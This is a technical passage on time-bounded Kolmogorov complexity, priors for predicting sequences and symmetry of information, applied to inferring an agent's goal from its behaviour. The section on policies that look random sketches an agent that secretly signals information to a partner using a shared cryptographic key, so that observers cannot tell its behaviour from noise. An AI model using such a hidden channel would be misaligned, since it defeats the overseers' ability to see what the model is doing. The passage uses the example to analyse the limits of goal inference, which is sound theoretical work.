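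The proven lower bounds are far below the running time of the known method. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that no deterministic algorithm solves MKtP in linear time. On random-access machines, which can jump to any place in memory, Brandt also rules out time proportional to n². Our table at T = 20 has about a million entries, so n² is about 10^12 steps, or 18 minutes of computing.

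Brandt repairs the argument that failed for Kt by avoiding the search through all strings of a given length. His program adds one bit at a time to a string that passes the test and moves to the next candidate when a string fails. This requires a sequence of strings that all pass, each one bit longer than the last, and the successive prefixes of Chaitin's Ω form such a sequence.

The stronger evidence against a fast algorithm depends on unproven assumptions. Brandt summarises earlier results showing that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve MKtP on most inputs, and report failure when it can't find the answer, only if randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Few researchers believe they can. A polynomial-time algorithm for Kt would qualify, because it would solve MKtP on every input.

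### An exponential lower bound for programs that guess

The nondeterministic variant, nKt, allows the program to guess. The program p receives a string w of t guessed bits, and

nKt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ },

where the minimum runs over all p and t that meet two conditions. For every w, the program must print either x or a failure symbol within t steps, and for at least one w it must print x. The brackets mean rounding up.

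This removes most of the bits Kt adds for search. In the panel with 10,000 buttons and lamps, exactly one combination of presses turns every lamp on. A program can guess the presses, check the lamps, and print the guess if it works. Checking takes about 10^8 steps, so a 1,000-bit program totals about 1,027 bits, compared with about 11,027 for exhaustive search under Kt. The method works only if the solution is unique, since otherwise different guesses could lead the program to print different answers.

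Let MnKtP be the problem of deciding, given x and a number s written as a row of s ones, whether nKt(x) ≤ s. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues prove that there is a constant ε > 0 such that

MnKtP ∉ NTIME[2^(εn)] ∩ coNTIME[2^(εn)],

where n is the length of the input. NTIME[2^(εn)] contains the problems whose "yes" answers a guessing machine can verify in about 2^(εn) steps, and coNTIME[2^(εn)] contains those whose "no" answers it can verify in that time. The theorem says that no machines can do both for MnKtP. An ordinary algorithm running in 2^(εn) steps would do both, so no such algorithm exists either. Before this, researchers had only ruled out polynomial time for the two kinds of verification together.

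The result doesn't settle the question for Kt, though the two definitions look similar. The proof uses guessing in a step that ordinary programs can't imitate, as explained below.

### Computing the priors

A predictor that uses the speed prior or the Kt-based prior has to add up the weights of many programs, not just find the best one. Filan and colleagues give upper bounds on the time needed to compute each prior to within any fixed relative error:

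| Prior | Any string of n bits | First n bits of a sequence computable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed prior | exponential, 2^O(n) | polynomial |
| Kt-based prior | doubly exponential, 2^(2^O(n)) | exponential, 2^(n^O(1)) |

The difference comes from the weight that remains after k phases. Under the speed prior, it is at most 2^(−k). Every n-bit string has a prior probability of at least about 2^(−2n), so roughly 2n phases are enough. Under the Kt-based prior, long programs that run quickly can still add substantially to the remaining weight. There may be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, each with a weight of 2^(−k−1) divided by the k + 1 steps needed to read it, which would total 1/(k + 1). The bound on the remaining weight therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, and the method needs about 2^n phases, each twice as long as the last. Filan and colleagues leave open how tight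 these bounds are, so a better method may exist.

The term "polynomial" in the table also leaves out a large constant. If a program p prints the sequence, the bound for the speed prior contains the factor 2^(2|p|). This factor is about 10^60 for the cart's 100-bit rule and 2^3,000 for a 1,500-bit goal and planner.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all strings. If a fast approximation existed, we could use it to generate a sequence whose next bit is always the one that is less probable under the approximation. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a predictor using the approximation should make only logarithmically many mistakes on it, but it would get every bit wrong.

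### Policies that look random

An agent's goal might be to tell a partner which way each gust blew without letting anyone else find out. They share a secret 256-bit key. After each gust, a short program computes a bit from the key and the history. The agent moves with the gust if the bit is 0 and against it if the bit is 1. The partner can compute the same bit and work out the gust's direction from the agent's move.

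If the program, including the key, takes 2,000 bits and needs 2^10 steps per move, it prints the whole table at T = 20 in about 2^30 steps. Its Kt total is 2,030 bits, compared with more than a million for the table. But with a good cipher, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish the table from a record of coin tosses, and trying all 2^256 keys is infeasible.

Such policies are called pseudorandom. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert with more than a negligible chance of success. Oliveira (2026) notes in *Asymmetry of Information, Cryptography, and Complexity Lower Bounds* that private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on them.

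An efficient method for computing Kt would distinguish the agent's policy from a table of real coin tosses, because the table almost certainly has a much higher Kt, about a million bits. So if pseudorandom policies exist, no such method does. Knowing that a short program exists also wouldn't give us the program. Goldberg and colleagues stress this difference between recognising compressible data and finding the compressed form, although they also survey results in which a test for structure is enough to build a learning algorithm.

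A failed search for a goal is therefore weak evidence that there is none, because it only rules out the descriptions we tried, whereas finding a short description proves that one exists. A failed search is stronger evidence when few goals are plausible. In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, for example, a program could try each of the four balloons as the goal. Goldberg and colleagues likewise expect restricted learning tasks to be more manageable than learning arbitrary small circuits, which is intractable under cryptographic conjectures.

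### Symmetry of information

For Kolmogorov complexity, describing two objects together takes about as many bits as describing one of them and then the other with the first as a given. For strings x and y of n bits,

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x) = K(y) + K(x | y),

up to an error proportional to log n. This is called symmetry of information, because it implies that x contains as much information about y as y does about x. The proof relies on exhaustive search, which adds nothing to K however long it takes.

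One-way functions show how symmetry of information can fail when a complexity measure includes running time. Let f be a one-way function that gives every n-bit string a different output, and let y = f(x) for a random x. A short, fast program prints y from x, so describing the pair takes about n bits. Describing y first also takes about n bits, and we still have to recover x. Oliveira credits Longpré and Watanabe with the observation that if symmetry held with an error of e bits, we could recover x from y in about 2^e steps. That argument concerns rKt, a version of Kt for randomised programs that print the right string with probability at least 2/3. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves, for another randomised, time-bounded measure, that one-way functions exist exactly when symmetry fails on average.

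Detlef Ronneburger proved the failure for Kt itself in 2004, without any assumption, and Goldberg, Hu and colleagues sketch the idea. Let x be the first n-bit string in alphabetical order whose Kt is above n/2, and let y be the first whose Kt given x is above n/2. Describing x, and then y given x, takes more than n bits in total. But one short program can find both. It runs every program of j bits for 2^(n/2−j) steps, lists the outputs and picks the first n-bit string missing from the list. It then repeats this with x as an input. Each round takes less than n² × 2^(n/2) steps, and the second round only doubles the time. The pair therefore has a Kt of about n/2, plus a term proportional to log n. With n = 1,000, the separate descriptions total more than 1,000 bits, while the pair takes about 521 bits plus the length of the short program.

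If symmetry of information held, a string's complexity would be roughly the complexity of its first half plus that of its second half given the first. We could then estimate the two parts separately, in about 2^(n/2) steps each instead of 2^n for the whole string. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026) prove an equivalence for rKt in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*. Up to logarithmic factors, symmetry holds with an error of e bits exactly when an algorithm can estimate rKt to within e bits in 2^e steps. An earlier theorem rules out such an algorithm when e is any fixed power of log n, so symmetry fails for rKt with errors of that size.

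The lower bound for nKt also comes from this link. If nKt were easy to compute, symmetry would hold for it, but Ronneburger's construction would then produce strings that violate symmetry. The first half of this argument needs random bits. A program that can guess can instead use a string that it guesses and verifies to be complex, but an ordinary program cannot. Whether symmetry fails for nKt without further assumptions is still open. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues show that if symmetry held for nKt, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

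### Splitting the total between goal and planner

Under Kolmogorov complexity, we can say how many bits of a behaviour's description belong to the goal, because describing the goal and then the behaviour takes the same number of bits, up to a logarithmic term, as describing them in the reverse order. Under Kt, the two totals may differ by more. Suppose an agent's goal contains a secret string and its behaviour reveals only a one-way function of that string. Describing the behaviour given the goal takes a few more bits, while describing the goal given the behaviour may take as many more bits as the secret has.

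Running time causes a second problem. Suppose the goal's scoring rule and the planner's instructions each come from a computation of 2^40 steps. If they are described separately, each description includes 40 bits for running time, for a total of 80. A single program that does both computations runs for 2^41 steps, so its description includes only 41 bits for running time. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence subtracts separate amounts for an agent's goal and its beliefs, so it may understate the agent's margin if both depend on the same long computation.

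Program lengths don't have this problem, because the lengths of the goal's code and the planner's code add up to G, apart from a few bits to join them. It is safer to state the two lengths separately and give one running time for the whole program than to divide a Kt total between goal and planner.
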